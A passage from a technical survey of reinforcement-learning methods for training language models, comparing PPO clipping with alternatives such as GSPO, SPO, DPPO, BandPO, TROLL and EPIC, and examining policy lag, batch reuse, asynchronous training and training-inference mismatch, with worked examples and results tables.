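Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define it as

s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts s in place of w in the clipped objective, so it keeps or drops each response as a unit, and all the tokens in a response that it keeps have the same weight.

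Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The reward applies to the whole response, so they argue that the correction for old samples should apply to the whole response too. They also argue that token ratios don't correct properly for old samples. Reweighting samples from one distribution to represent another works on average over many samples, but training uses only one sampled token in each context, so the token ratios mostly add noise.

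The exponent 1/|y| keeps a few tokens from causing large swings in the ratio and lets responses of different lengths share one clip range. It also brings s very close to 1, so the clip range has to be much narrower. Zheng and colleagues use a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for the GRPO runs in the same paper.

The upper limit of 1.0004 lets the probability of a whole 1,000-token response rise by a factor of about 1.5 per iteration. For a 10,000-token response, the factor is about 55. If the limit held exactly, a 500-fold increase would take 16 iterations for the shorter response and 2 for the longer one.

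Suppose a 1,000-token response has a positive advantage, and one token doubles in probability while the rest stay the same. Then s is 1.0007, so GSPO drops the entire response, while GRPO would drop only that token. If another token halves in probability at the same time, s returns to 1 and GSPO keeps the entire response. GSPO limits the net change in a response's probability, so large changes in individual tokens can pass if they cancel out.

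This cancellation is useful in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In one 48-layer model, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only if the current policy reused the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO did not need this workaround and reached higher scores with the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

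GSPO also scored higher than GRPO in Liu and Chen's smaller comparison, 19.0% to 17.5% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit.

The benefit may come from the mask alone. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO-style training with and without s as a weight, keeping the response-level clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlap. This is unsurprising with a clip range as narrow as Zheng and colleagues'. The mask removes positive-advantage responses with weights above 1.0004 and negative-advantage responses with weights below 0.9997, so most of the remaining weights are probably close to 1.

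## How far a clipped policy actually moves

TRPO's trust region limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. PPO's clipping only drops the gradients of some sampled tokens, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on that divergence, or even on the probability ratio. In several experiments, ratios went far beyond the clip range.

### Ratios outside the clip range

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the objective allows this with a two-token example. The old policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, and their advantages are +1 and −1. With ε = 0.2, the clipped objective reaches its maximum of 0.2 when the probabilities move to 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.99 and 0.01 the objective is still 0.2, so it does not favor the smaller move, even though the step KL has grown from 0.02 to 1.6 nats.

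Shared parameters and momentum can then move the ratios further outside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, even though the clipping threshold was 1.2. They still think clipping helps keep ratios from going too far past the range, though it doesn't strictly limit them.

A clipped policy can move much further when its network is larger. In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks and recorded the largest batch average of |w − 1|, the ratio's distance from 1, during each run. With three-layer policy networks, this maximum was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks, but 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six, and PPO's returns fell on every task. They kept the other settings the same for the deeper networks, so a lower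 learning rate might have prevented some of this. On Atari games with a larger image network, clipping failed to control the ratios even at ε = 0.1.

The expected value of |w − 1| over fresh samples from the old policy is twice the total variation distance, so it can't exceed 2. These averages therefore don't measure divergence. An average in the thousands must come from a few extreme ratios, or from a policy fitted to the particular actions in the batch. In either case, clipping has not kept the ratios near 1. Xie and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues among the earlier researchers who found ratios outside the clipping range.

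### SPO's quadratic penalty

Simple policy optimization (SPO), the method in the same paper, replaces the flat part of PPO's objective with a curve that turns downwards. For each sampled action, it maximises

w · A − (|A| / 2ε) · (w − 1)²

The slope with respect to the ratio w is A − (|A|/ε) · (w − 1). It is zero at w = 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and at w = 1 − ε when it is negative, so the best ratio for each sample is at the edge of the clip range. Beyond the edge, the slope changes sign, and gradient ascent moves the ratio back toward the edge.

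With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the slope of PPO's objective with respect to the ratio is zero at a ratio of 1.46, while SPO's is −1.3. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, to 0.7, PPO's slope is 1 and SPO's is 2.5. The two slopes are equal at a ratio of 1, so SPO doesn't shorten the first step on a batch, but if that step is too large, the next one can undo part of it.

SPO limited the ratios in the robot experiments, where its largest batch average was 0.194 with either network depth. With seven layers, it also earned higher returns than PPO on all six tasks, by 4,770 to 614 in the most lopsided case. With three layers, the results were split, and PPO earned more on three tasks. On those three, PPO's ratios had stayed close to the clip range, and SPO's had moved less than half as far. Tighter control seems to have helped when PPO's ratios moved far outside the clip range, but it often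 seems to have slowed learning when they stayed close to it.

SPO's penalty is proportional to |A|, so it doesn't restrain an action with zero advantage. Like clipping, it covers only the sampled actions. It also measures change only by the ratio, which could make it very harsh on rare tokens in a language model. If the probability of a token with an advantage of +1 rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100 and the slope of SPO's objective is −494. CFPO, a method for language models, nevertheless uses this penalty in place of clipping.

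### A ratio of 1 can hide a large divergence

Wang and colleagues prove that even if the ratios of sampled actions stayed inside the clip range, the step KL could be arbitrarily large when there are at least three possible actions. Suppose the old policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the sampled token is A. The updated policy leaves A at 0.5, raises B to 0.4999 and cuts C to 0.0001. A's ratio is exactly 1, but the step KL is 1.78 nats, and it grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero.

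Xie and colleagues object that this is an extreme case built on a single data point. With many samples from the same context, some would be token C, whose ratio of 0.0004 would make the change visible. If every token's ratio stayed within 0.2 of 1, the total variation would be at most 0.1. The step KL would be at most about 0.02, using the EPIC paper's approximation of ε²/2.

Their objection is weaker for language models, because training usually samples one token in any given context. Qi and colleagues describe PPO's test as a noisy, single-sample estimate of total variation. Averaging over thousands of contexts can still reveal a large average change, but PPO decides whether to keep each token's gradient using only that token's ratio.

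### Rare and common tokens

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much probability has moved. Qi and colleagues contrast a rare token that becomes a hundred times as likely with a common token that becomes somewhat less likely. The divergences in the table treat the policy as a choice between two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. If the sampled token's probability goes from p to q, the two-outcome KL is

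p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO's response at ε = 0.2 | Probability moved | Two-outcome KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 100 | Drops the gradient | 0.00099 | 0.0009 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Keeps the gradient | 0.19 | 0.18 nats |

PPO stops the first change but lets the second continue, although the probability moved and the divergence are both about 190 times larger for the second.

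A KL cap allows very different changes from a ratio cap. The next table uses a KL cap of 0.0204 nats, which gives the same range as the ratio cap at a probability of 0.5.

| Old probability | Allowed by a ratio cap of ±20% | Allowed by a KL cap of 0.0204 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.0005 to 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.955 to 0.9995 |

The rare token's probability can more than quadruple under the KL cap, but can rise by at most a fifth under the ratio cap. The KL cap limits decreases in the common token's probability much more strictly than the ratio cap does.

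Changing ε doesn't remove the mismatch. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 at ε = 0.2. Letting it rise by 0.4 would require an ε of 5. The clip range would then allow a token at 0.8 to rise by 4.0, but its probability can rise by only 0.2 before reaching 1, so the upper limit would have no effect on it.

Language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues measured this on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratios of rare tokens fluctuated widely, while the total variation stayed fairly steady. A rare token's ratio can therefore be outside the clip range before the policy has changed.

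There is direct evidence that PPO clipping restrains rare tokens too much. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. Removing the clipping limits only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made the reward rise substantially faster.

### DPPO's divergence mask

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) as a replacement. It keeps PPO's direction test but changes the proximity test. DPPO checks whether the divergence D between the old and current distributions at a token exceeds a threshold, whereas PPO compares the ratio with a clip range.

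Computing D over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO uses the two outcomes from the tables above. It measures the change with either the KL formula or total variation, which is the absolute change in the token's probability. A fuller version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and groups the rest together.

Both versions can underestimate the true divergence. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the two-outcome divergence for A is zero because A's probability hasn't changed. The top-20 version would detect the shift from C to B. The two versions still performed about equally well on competition mathematics, so the shifts that the two-outcome version misses may be uncommon in practice or do little damage.

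A stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model was known to be able to solve. A model trained with a stable algorithm should eventually solve all of them. DPPO came close to this, while policy gradient methods with no limit on divergence, including CISPO, eventually collapsed.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the least restraint that would prevent the collapse. Dropping the gradient of negative-advantage tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more prevented it, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of the updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a tiny share of tokens seems to have caused the instability.

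This result supports having some limit, but it is weak evidence against ratio clipping. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so PPO with ε = 0.2 would have dropped its gradient too. The claim that PPO allows harmful changes to common tokens depends on cases like the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which the experiment did not isolate.

DPPO's advantage is clearer in the larger comparisons. Across five set-ups, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, it learned faster than CISPO and than GRPO with a raised upper clip limit, and it avoided the collapses that affected the other methods in some runs. In two RLHF experiments, it also raised a learned reward model's score faster than GRPO did, though that score is only a proxy reward.

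### Clip ranges that follow the probability

BandPO keeps the ratio test but gives each token its own clip range, set by the highest and lowest ratios the token could have within a KL budget. Finding each limit means solving for only one unknown, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. For a given change in one token's probability, KL is smallest when all the other probabilities are scaled by the same factor, so the two-outcome formula gives the exact limits. The right-hand column of the interval table gives an example of such a range.

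A ratio outside the range proves that the full distribution has exceeded the KL budget. The distribution can also exceed the budget while the ratio is inside the range, because the other tokens may have exchanged probability among themselves, as B and C did. So although BandPO makes the clip range less restrictive for rare tokens, the range still does not bound the step KL.

Li and colleagues report that, on mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO consistently outperformed both GRPO and a version with a raised upper limit. Before PPO was adopted for language models, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) also adjusted the clip range to fit within a trust region in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, and argued that this improved exploration.

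### TROLL's projection

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection that enforces a KL limit on the whole distribution at each token. If the network's new distribution π̃ is too far from the old one, TROLL substitutes the closest distribution that satisfies the limit:

minimise KL(π̂ ‖ π̃) subject to KL(π̂ ‖ π_old) ≤ δ

The solution is a weighted average of the two sets of log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

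log π̂ = (η · log π_old + log π̃) / (η + 1) + constant

η is zero if the new distribution already satisfies the limit, and otherwise just large enough to bring it back to the limit. Suppose the old policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, the updated network gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.02 nats. The projection then returns about 0.6 and 0.4, with η ≈ 4.4.

TROLL computes the probability ratio from the projected distribution and differentiates through the projection, so tokens at the limit still contribute gradients. The strict limit applies only to this projected distribution, which is used in the training objective. The network itself still outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it generates the next batch without the projection. TROLL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the network towards the projected distribution, but this is only a soft limit.

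TROLL stores at most 64 tokens per position to save memory and compute. Usually 5 to 10 cover 99.999% of the probability. Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under five training algorithms. The table shows success rates on held-out problems from the training dataset.

| Algorithm | Clipping | TROLL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% |
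| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% |

Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE++ differ from GRPO mainly in how they normalise advantages. The GSPO run with clipping diverged, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported stable training for GSPO, so the divergence may be due more to the set-up than to clipping. The gains were smaller on a wider collection of mathematics tests, where GRPO rose from 54.1% to 55.1% and Dr.GRPO fell from 54.9% to 54.6%.

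TROLL projected roughly as many tokens as clipping clipped, so the gains didn't come simply from restraining more tokens. A smaller limit δ slowed learning but didn't change the final success rate, while a larger one lowered that rate. TROLL also handled large batches better than clipping did, where the later updates use older samples. All the models were dense, with up to 14 billion parameters, and Becker and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models to future work.

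### Small changes that compound along a response

A response's probability ratio is the product of its token ratios, so token-level changes well inside the clip range can compound into a large change. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely as before. The token changes need not cancel out, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and each token's own gradient therefore pushes its ratio in the same direction.

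In the EPIC paper, Li and colleagues argue that the quantity to limit is the prefix ratio, the product of the token ratios from the start of the response up to the current token:

w₁:ₜ = w₁ · w₂ · … · wₜ

The argument comes from an exact formula for the change in expected reward. Averaged over responses from the old policy, it is

J(π) − J(π_old) = E[ Σ_t w₁:ₜ · A_t ]

where J here stands for the expected reward alone and A_t is the exact advantage of token t under the old policy. Unlike the token ratio in TRPO's surrogate, the prefix ratio also corrects for the changed probability of reaching that point in the text.

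EPIC derives its limits from the function φ(w) = w − 1 − log w, which is zero at w = 1 and positive elsewhere. The average of φ over the old policy's prefixes equals the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over prefixes. EPIC lets φ grow in proportion to prefix length, and allows a larger φ for prefixes that were unlikely under the old policy. With the paper's settings and a typical token probability of 0.8, the upper limits are as follows.

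| Length of prefix | EPIC's limit on the prefix ratio | Product of PPO's limits of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 100 tokens | 1.9 | 83 million |
| 1,000 tokens | 5.1 | more than 10⁷⁹ |

The values in PPO's column are theoretical upper bounds that no real update would come near, but they show that the token limits don't meaningfully restrict a long response. GSPO also restricts the whole response, but keeps or drops it as a unit. EPIC applies its limit at each position, so it can keep early tokens and drop later ones once the prefix has moved too far.

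Even so, EPIC drops gradients instead of moving ratios back within its limits, and the paper's two-token example shows that such a method can't guarantee that ratios stay within them.

Li and colleagues tested EPIC on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with eight updates per batch and three runs per method. The scores are average accuracies on four sets of competition problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
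|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| GSPO | 32.8% |
| RIPO | 33.0% |
| CTPO | 34.0% |
| DAPO | 35.5% |
| EPIC | 39.3% |

RIPO adapts the clip range to the old probability, much as BandPO does, and CTPO limits the prefix ratio with bounds that depend on the position in the response. Both scored lower than DAPO, whose listed settings differ from GRPO's only in an upper clip limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2. That small change accounts for 6.8 of the 10.7 points between GRPO and EPIC, so a better-tuned clip range might close more of the gap. The other methods used their published default limits. Each run's score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same problems, which probably inflates every method's score somewhat.

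### Every limit starts from a recent policy

All of these methods measure change from the old policy or from the behaviour policy, which generated the samples. They differ in what they limit and in what they do once the policy crosses the limit.

| Method | Quantity it limits | Action beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Ratio of the sampled token | Drops the gradient |
| SPO | Ratio of the sampled action | Pulls the ratio back |
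| DPPO | Estimated divergence at each token | Drops the gradient |
| BandPO | Ratio, within a range set by a KL budget | Drops the gradient |
| TROLL | KL of the distribution at each token | Projects it and pulls the network back |
| EPIC | Ratio of the whole prefix | Drops the gradient |

The choice between the old policy and the behaviour policy matters when the generating and training programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Many open-source systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program and use those in the ratio. Qi and colleagues found that this let the mismatch grow until training collapsed. Switching an otherwise stable version of DPPO to the recomputed probabilities was enough to cause the collapse. Using the behaviour policy's recorded probabilities prevented it, and they estimate that skipping the recomputation saves about a quarter of the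 training compute.

The recorded probabilities still come from a recent version of the model. Becker and colleagues state that TROLL doesn't tie the policy to a fixed reference, and neither do the other limits in the table. The starting point changes with each batch, and a rare token can then gain probability faster under a KL cap than under a ratio cap. Under a cap of 0.0204 nats per batch, a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.045 after one batch, 0.099 after two and 0.17 after three. Under an exact ratio cap of 1.2, it would reach only 0.017 after three.

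## Reusing each batch for several updates

A limit measured from the old policy has no effect until the policy has moved away from it. How much room it has to act therefore depends on how many gradient updates the trainer makes before taking the next snapshot:

updates per batch = passes × batch size / minibatch size

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) splits each batch of 1,024 responses into minibatches of 256 and passes over them once, making four updates per batch. A second pass would make eight. Policy lag is the number of updates between the policy that generated the samples and the current one. With a single pass, it rises from 0 at the first update to 3 at the fourth, then returns to 0 with the next batch.

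### From one update to many

With one update per batch, PPO clipping does nothing. The learning rate then sets the size of the step, sometimes together with gradient-norm clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold such as 1.0. Most trainers use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so shrinking every batch's gradient by the same factor hardly changes the step. The threshold therefore matters mainly when one batch produces an unusually large gradient.

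Clipping starts to take effect with more updates. Suppose a policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, their advantages are +1 and −1, and every update raises the log-odds of the better action by 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the better action's probability changes as follows.

| Updates on the batch | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
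| 8 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

After the fifth update the two ratios are 1.24 and 0.76, so PPO drops both gradients and the policy stops changing. In a real network, tokens leave the clip range at different times, and shared parameters and momentum keep changing the probabilities of tokens whose gradients PPO has already dropped. The policy therefore tends to change more slowly over the updates on a batch rather than stopping.

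In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured the effect on a 0.6-billion-parameter model they trained on an arithmetic game for 40 batches. The distance in the table is the KL divergence from a model trained on fresh samples, in multiples of the usual divergence between two models trained that way.

| Training | Distance | Test accuracy |
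|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 13 | 26.4% |
| Four updates, clipped | 14 | 26.2% |
| Four updates, not clipped | 336 | 0.0% |

All three runs sampled from a low-precision copy of the model, which is why even the single-update run fell well short of the 46.5% reached by training on fresh samples. Clipping removed almost all of the further drop in performance from the three additional updates.

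Reusing a batch for more updates loses some of the training signal. *BAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO clips more tokens as its samples get older, and that training still becomes less stable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Each run lasted 1,600 updates, so the trainer renewed the old policy 400 times with 4 updates per batch and only 100 times with 16. Yet most of the old samples were still usable, since 80% to 95% of tokens passed the paper's test of whether a token still counts as a sample from the current policy.

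*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) widened the clip range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 when reusing samples heavily. Few tokens then fell outside the range, and the model learned quickly early in training. The paper identifies negative-advantage tokens with low ratios as the trigger for collapse. The ordinary clip range would have dropped the gradients of these tokens. At high lag, a single clip range has trouble letting useful updates through while blocking harmful ones.

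### Minibatches and repeated passes

Suppose one trainer splits 512 responses into four minibatches and passes over them once, while another uses all 512 at every update and makes four passes. Both make four updates and reach a lag of 3, but the second trainer uses each response four times instead of once.

Each additional pass also applies any error in the advantages again. If a response reaches the right answer by a lucky guess, every pass makes that guess more likely. New samples would include other responses that guess the same way and fail, which would cancel some of the error.

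The choice of software can determine which kind of lag a run has. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* that verl supports both minibatches and repeated passes, but the training library TRL supports only repeated passes. A recipe with one pass and several minibatches can therefore produce clipping in verl but not in TRL.

### The CFPO reasoning experiments

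To compare the two kinds of lag, Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems, without a reference KL penalty. Half used GRPO with ε = 0.2. The other half used clipping-free policy optimization (CFPO), which replaces GRPO's clipping with SPO's quadratic penalty. The two methods are equivalent with a single update per batch, so any difference between them comes from reuse.

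They used TRL to train 48 of the models, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark for the base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning.

| Model and method | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 50.6% | 55.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% |
| 1.5B, CFPO | 51.4% | 57.4% | 53.0% | 38.0% |
| 3B, GRPO | 64.2% | 64.8% | 46.2% | 22.0% |
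| 3B, CFPO | 63.4% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B, GRPO | 73.0% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 0.2% |
| 7B, CFPO | 70.4% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 20.6% |

GRPO collapsed at 8 passes on the two smaller models and at 16 on the largest. CFPO lasted longer but broke down at 16 passes on the 1.5B and 7B models. The instruction-tuned models followed the same pattern under GRPO, while CFPO kept each of them at 50% or above with 16 passes.

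A lower learning rate, rather than model size, may have protected the 7B model. Çağatan and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.000001, a third of the rate for the smaller models, so each pass probably changed it less.

Collapse was also uneven across benchmarks. After 16 passes of GRPO, the 3B base model still solved 67% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The table shows no sign of collapse in the 1.5B model under CFPO at 8 passes, but its GSM8K score had already fallen from 57% at 4 passes to 28%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute CFPO's weaker GSM8K scores to unfinished answers and answers in the wrong language rather than worse reasoning.

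Nor did heavy reuse buy any accuracy. GRPO's best MATH500 score came at two or four passes for all six starting models.

The other 32 models, all trained from the 3B base model in verl, differed in both sources of lag, the number of passes over each batch and the number of minibatches per pass. With one pass, training did not collapse when the batch was split into up to eight minibatches, but it became unstable at about eight passes. Four passes were safe alone, but adding minibatches could still cause collapse. Eight updates on different responses are therefore less risky than eight on the same responses, though the two sources of lag add up.

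The clip fraction rose sharply before GRPO became unstable. The KL divergence between successive policies was similar for GRPO and CFPO, so larger steps between batches don't explain why GRPO collapsed earlier. Both methods limit policy updates, so the sweep can't show how soon GRPO would have failed without a limit.

Training can also become unstable with a single pass over each batch. In Qi and colleagues' set-up, with four minibatches and one pass, PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed. DPPO's divergence mask kept training stable with the same number of updates, but DPPO also became unstable when its advantages relied partly on the critic's predictions instead of entirely on the final reward. Lag makes errors in the advantages more harmful, but those errors can also destabilise training that an update limit had kept stable.

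### Separating the behaviour policy from the proximal policy

Ordinary PPO uses π_old for two purposes, and Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, argue that they need not involve the same policy. Dividing by the probabilities of the behaviour policy, π_b, corrects for the fact that the current policy did not generate the samples. The proximal policy, π_prox, is the one from which clipping measures change. Hilton and colleagues' decoupled objective gives each its own place:

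E[ (π_prox / π_b) · min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ], with w = π / π_prox

When clipping leaves a sample's gradient in place, the two ratios, π/π_prox and π_prox/π_b, multiply to π/π_b, which correctly accounts for the sample having been drawn from π_b. Whether clipping removes the gradient depends only on how the policy has changed since π_prox.

Suppose the behaviour policy gave a positive-advantage token a probability of 0.10, a more recent snapshot gives it 0.20, and the current policy gives it 0.22.

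| Old policy | Ratio that PPO clips | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy for both purposes | 2.2 | 0 |
| Recent policy for both purposes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Decoupled | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If PPO uses the behaviour policy for both purposes, it drops the token because of changes that happened before this batch. If it uses the recent policy for both, it keeps the token but gives it half the correct weight.

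Hilton and colleagues tested all three versions on 16 video games, holding samples in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before training on them. Using the recent policy for both purposes made training highly unstable after even a short delay. Using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning. The decoupled objective performed only slightly worse until the samples were about eight iterations old, when the agent had taken more than 500,000 further steps in the games.

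This changes the usual trust-region explanation of clipping, which is that samples become misleading once the policy has moved far from the one that generated them, so the trainer should keep it close to that behaviour policy. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it's enough to stay close to *some* recent policy, provided that the weights correct for the policy that actually generated the samples. On this view, clipping limits how fast the policy changes. They admit that this conflicts with the original TRPO results, and suggest that constraints were just easier to tune at the time.

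The conclusion has limits even in the same experiments, where clipping from the behaviour policy gave useful extra stability when samples were very stale. Language models may also tolerate less delay than game-playing agents, because token-level weights don't correct for changes earlier in the text.

If clipping limits how fast the policy changes, renewing the proximal policy more often loosens that limit. Smaller batches do this in ordinary PPO because the trainer takes a new snapshot after fewer samples. Hilton and colleagues replaced the snapshot with a moving average of recent network weights, whose age they could set independently of the batch size. Using a relative of PPO with a step KL penalty, they cut the batch size by a factor of 256 and adjusted the learning rate and other settings to match. The average final score changed by only 0.05, while the best runs scored about 0.8.

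They also give rules of thumb for the clip fraction. If it is far below 1%, they recommend collecting larger batches, so that more updates start from the same snapshot, or using an older moving average. If it is far above 10% with one pass, or 20% with several, the learning rate is often too high.

### Stale samples in asynchronous training

Delays like those in the buffer experiment are now common in language-model training. Some responses take much longer to generate than others, and a synchronous trainer has to wait for the slowest one in each batch. An asynchronous system keeps updating the policy while other machines generate text, so samples can be several updates old when the trainer first uses them. Even a run that makes only one update per batch can therefore have a large policy lag.

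AReaL, one such system, limits how stale its samples may become. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it interrupts unfinished responses when new weights arrive and continues them with the updated policy, so several versions of the policy may generate parts of a single response. AReaL handles this with the decoupled objective. The paper's own system instead lets each generating machine finish its current minibatch before loading new weights. Because this system keeps the lag small, it uses unmodified GRPO.

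*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates lag that builds up while a response is being written from lag that builds up while it waits for the trainer. Discarding the oldest samples may remove too many of the harder problems, because these tend to have longer responses, which are older by the time they are finished.

Whether stale samples do harm depends on the learning rate as well as the lag, since ten updates at a high learning rate can change the policy far more than ten at a low one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The trainer made one update per batch and sent new weights to the sampler after every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table gives the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

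| Updates between synchronisations | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run stayed stable when the product of the synchronisation interval and the learning rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, only the learning rate determined when, and halving it doubled the time to collapse. A run can therefore improve for a long time before it collapses. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took twice as many updates to collapse at the same learning rates.

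These runs used a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, gradient-norm clipping at 1.0 and a reference KL penalty with β = 0.001. Together, these did not prevent collapse, but a lower learning rate or more frequent synchronisation did. Song and colleagues did not vary the clip range or β, so a narrower clip range or a larger β might have helped.

A similar trade-off would explain why the 7B model did not collapse in the CFPO experiments. For GRPO on the base models, the number of passes multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the runs that did not collapse and at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ in those that did. This threshold is several times higher than in the asynchronous runs, so it evidently depends on the set-up.

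### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Even without any lag, the ratio may differ from 1 at the first update, because the sampling and training programs can compute different probabilities for the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) calls this training–inference mismatch. It arises because the programs round numbers differently and do calculations in a different order. Storing the sampler's weights at low precision to save time increases the mismatch.

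*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the ratio into two factors. The update ratio compares the current policy with the old one, using the training program for both. The mismatch ratio divides the training program's probability for a token under the old policy by the sampler's. If the sampler gave a rare token 0.0010 and the training program gives it 0.0013, the mismatch ratio is 1.3.

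What clipping restrains therefore depends on the probability in the denominator, which a trainer can obtain in three ways.

| Denominator of the clipped ratio | Changes that affect the ratio |
|---|---|
| The sampler's recorded probability | Mismatch, earlier lag and updates on this batch |
| The training program's probability with the sampler's weights | Earlier lag and updates on this batch |
| The training program's probability just before this batch | Updates on this batch |

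Li and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. In one experiment, the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 batches. PPO used the last denominator in the table, without correcting for the samples' true source, and ended 699 times as far from fresh-sample training as two fresh-sample runs were from each other. Without clipping, the figure was 534. Both versions scored 0% on the test problems. Clipping limited movement within each batch, but the gap between the policy and the sampler kept growing. The same combination, with the recent policy serving both purposes, was highly unstable in the video-game experiments.

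Li and colleagues' own method clips relative to the sampler's weights and also corrects for mismatch. It ended at 1.9 times the usual distance, with 31.7% accuracy. A method that reweighted the samples by their true source, without PPO clipping, did about as well, ending at 2.1 times the usual distance with 32.0% accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting for the source of the samples rather than from clipping.

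The mismatch from the low-precision sampler stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training, whereas the lag of the outdated sampler grew a hundredfold. An average of 0.02 is well inside the clip range, but it added up to 8.9 nats over long responses. *QaRL* (2026) corrects for mismatch with a weight separate from PPO's ratio, an idea taken from the decoupled objective. In Li and colleagues' low-precision experiment, weights that corrected for the sampler's true probabilities raised accuracy to 43.2%, compared with 26.2% for PPO, whose clipped ratio did not include the mismatch.

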